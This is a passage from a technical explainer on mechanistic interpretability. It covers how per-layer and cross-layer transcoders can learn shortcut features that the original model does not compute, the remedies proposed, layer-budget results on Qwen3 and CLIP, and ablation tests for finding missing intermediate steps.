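A per-layer transcoder can also produce the right outputs by a method the original layer doesn't use. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two ReLU neurons per input. Olah made 5% of the training data copies of one data point p, which has 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder then developed a feature that recognizes p as a whole and outputs p, although the layer treats p like any other input. The sparsity penalty favors this feature because it replaces three active features with one.

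Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the layer's matrix of derivatives. At p, the real layer's first output does not respond to its second input, so that derivative is 0. The memorized feature, p · ReLU(λ p·x − b), makes it λ. Adding a penalty for the difference between the real layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's largely removed the memorized feature, though some other features were still slightly off. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well the two Jacobians align in six transcoders for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the MLP itself with only its most important neurons kept.

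For CLTs, the most direct remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. In the example above, the shortcut's penalty would then be √2 + 1, the same as the two-step circuit's. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over layers. One possible reason is that tanh still levels off, so one feature with a large total length is penalized less than two with small ones. The researchers also proposed letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would prevent the longest jumps and cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a feature could still skip a step within its window. The researchers had tested neither idea when they proposed them.

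### How the features are distributed over layers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, changed how a CLT divides its active features among layers. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with exactly 360 active features per token. One version gave every layer ten. Theirs ranked the features of all layers together by activation times joined output length and kept the top 360.

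| Layers | Error with ten features per layer | Active features with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| First few | About 5–12% | 13.8 in layer 3 |
| Middle | Over 40% in layers 15–19 | 12–14 in most of layers 10–22, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16 |
| Last | Under 4% in layer 36 | 0.9 in layer 36 |

The error is the share of the MLP output's variance that the CLT fails to explain. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features each layer got from the shared budget had a correlation of 0.85 with the layer's difficulty. The early layers got more features than their low error would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues connect with the argument that early features can write to all later layers with little downside. The last nine layers lost most of their features and were reconstructed slightly worse.

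This CLT's budget peaked in the middle of the network, so it did not push everything into the first two layers. But fixing the total does not remove the incentive to skip steps. An early feature that covers ten layers uses one of the 360 places, while ten separate features use ten. Ranking by joined length also favors features that write to many layers. The shared budget raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902, but neither score measures whether the intermediate steps are the model's own.

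The results differ for vision models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its 12-layer image network has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token for the whole image. The table shows the accuracy of the model with 32-pixel patches on an image classification test with 100 categories. The unmodified model scored 80.4%.

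| MLP outputs replaced | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, all layers | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| All tokens, last nine layers | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All tokens, all layers | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The two kinds of transcoder performed similarly, and neither could replace all the MLPs without a clear loss in performance. Similar classification accuracy does not mean that the two found similar circuits, because a network can still produce the right label after large internal changes.

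Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much of each predicted MLP output came from features of earlier layers. For image patches, most of it came from features of the same layer, while for the summary token the contributions were spread widely over depth. A CLT therefore does not always skip layers when it can. When the researchers removed the most important source layer from the prediction for the final MLP, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. This changed the CLT's prediction but left the computation in the earlier MLPs unchanged, so it does not show where the model itself does the computation.

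### Looking for the missing step in the model

Suppose a CLT has one early feature that writes to layers A and B. In the original model, layer B may compute the same feature in parallel with A, amplify what A wrote, or use A's output to compute something new. The test for layers that share a computation, which removes A's contribution only from B's input, can also distinguish these cases.

| What the model does | Effect on B's output | Direction in which B writes | Is the single feature accurate? |
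|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers compute the feature in parallel | Little or none | Same as A | Yes |
| B amplifies what A wrote | Shrinks | Same as A | Yes for depth, but it hides the dependence |
| B computes a new feature from A's | Shrinks or disappears | A new one | No |

In the toy network, subtracting e, f, g and h from the second layer's input makes i equal to ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, which shows that the second layer computes i from these features. The experiment has to cut the connection between the layers, because ablating the second layer's neuron would remove i even if that neuron had computed it directly from a, b, c and d.

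In real models, a feature's direction can drift from layer to layer, so an amplified feature may look new, and later components may compensate for what a researcher removes. A model may also take both routes at once. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph for Gemma-2-2B with Texas features that lead to "say Austin" and paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. Removing Texas from the residual stream would show how much the answer depends on the middle step. If the model still answered "Austin", the direct route would be real, at least as a backup.

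If a CLT has skipped the middle step, the feature for that step is missing from its graph. The researcher then has to find a candidate feature to remove in another way, such as with a probe or a per-layer transcoder, as with the verb features in the software license.
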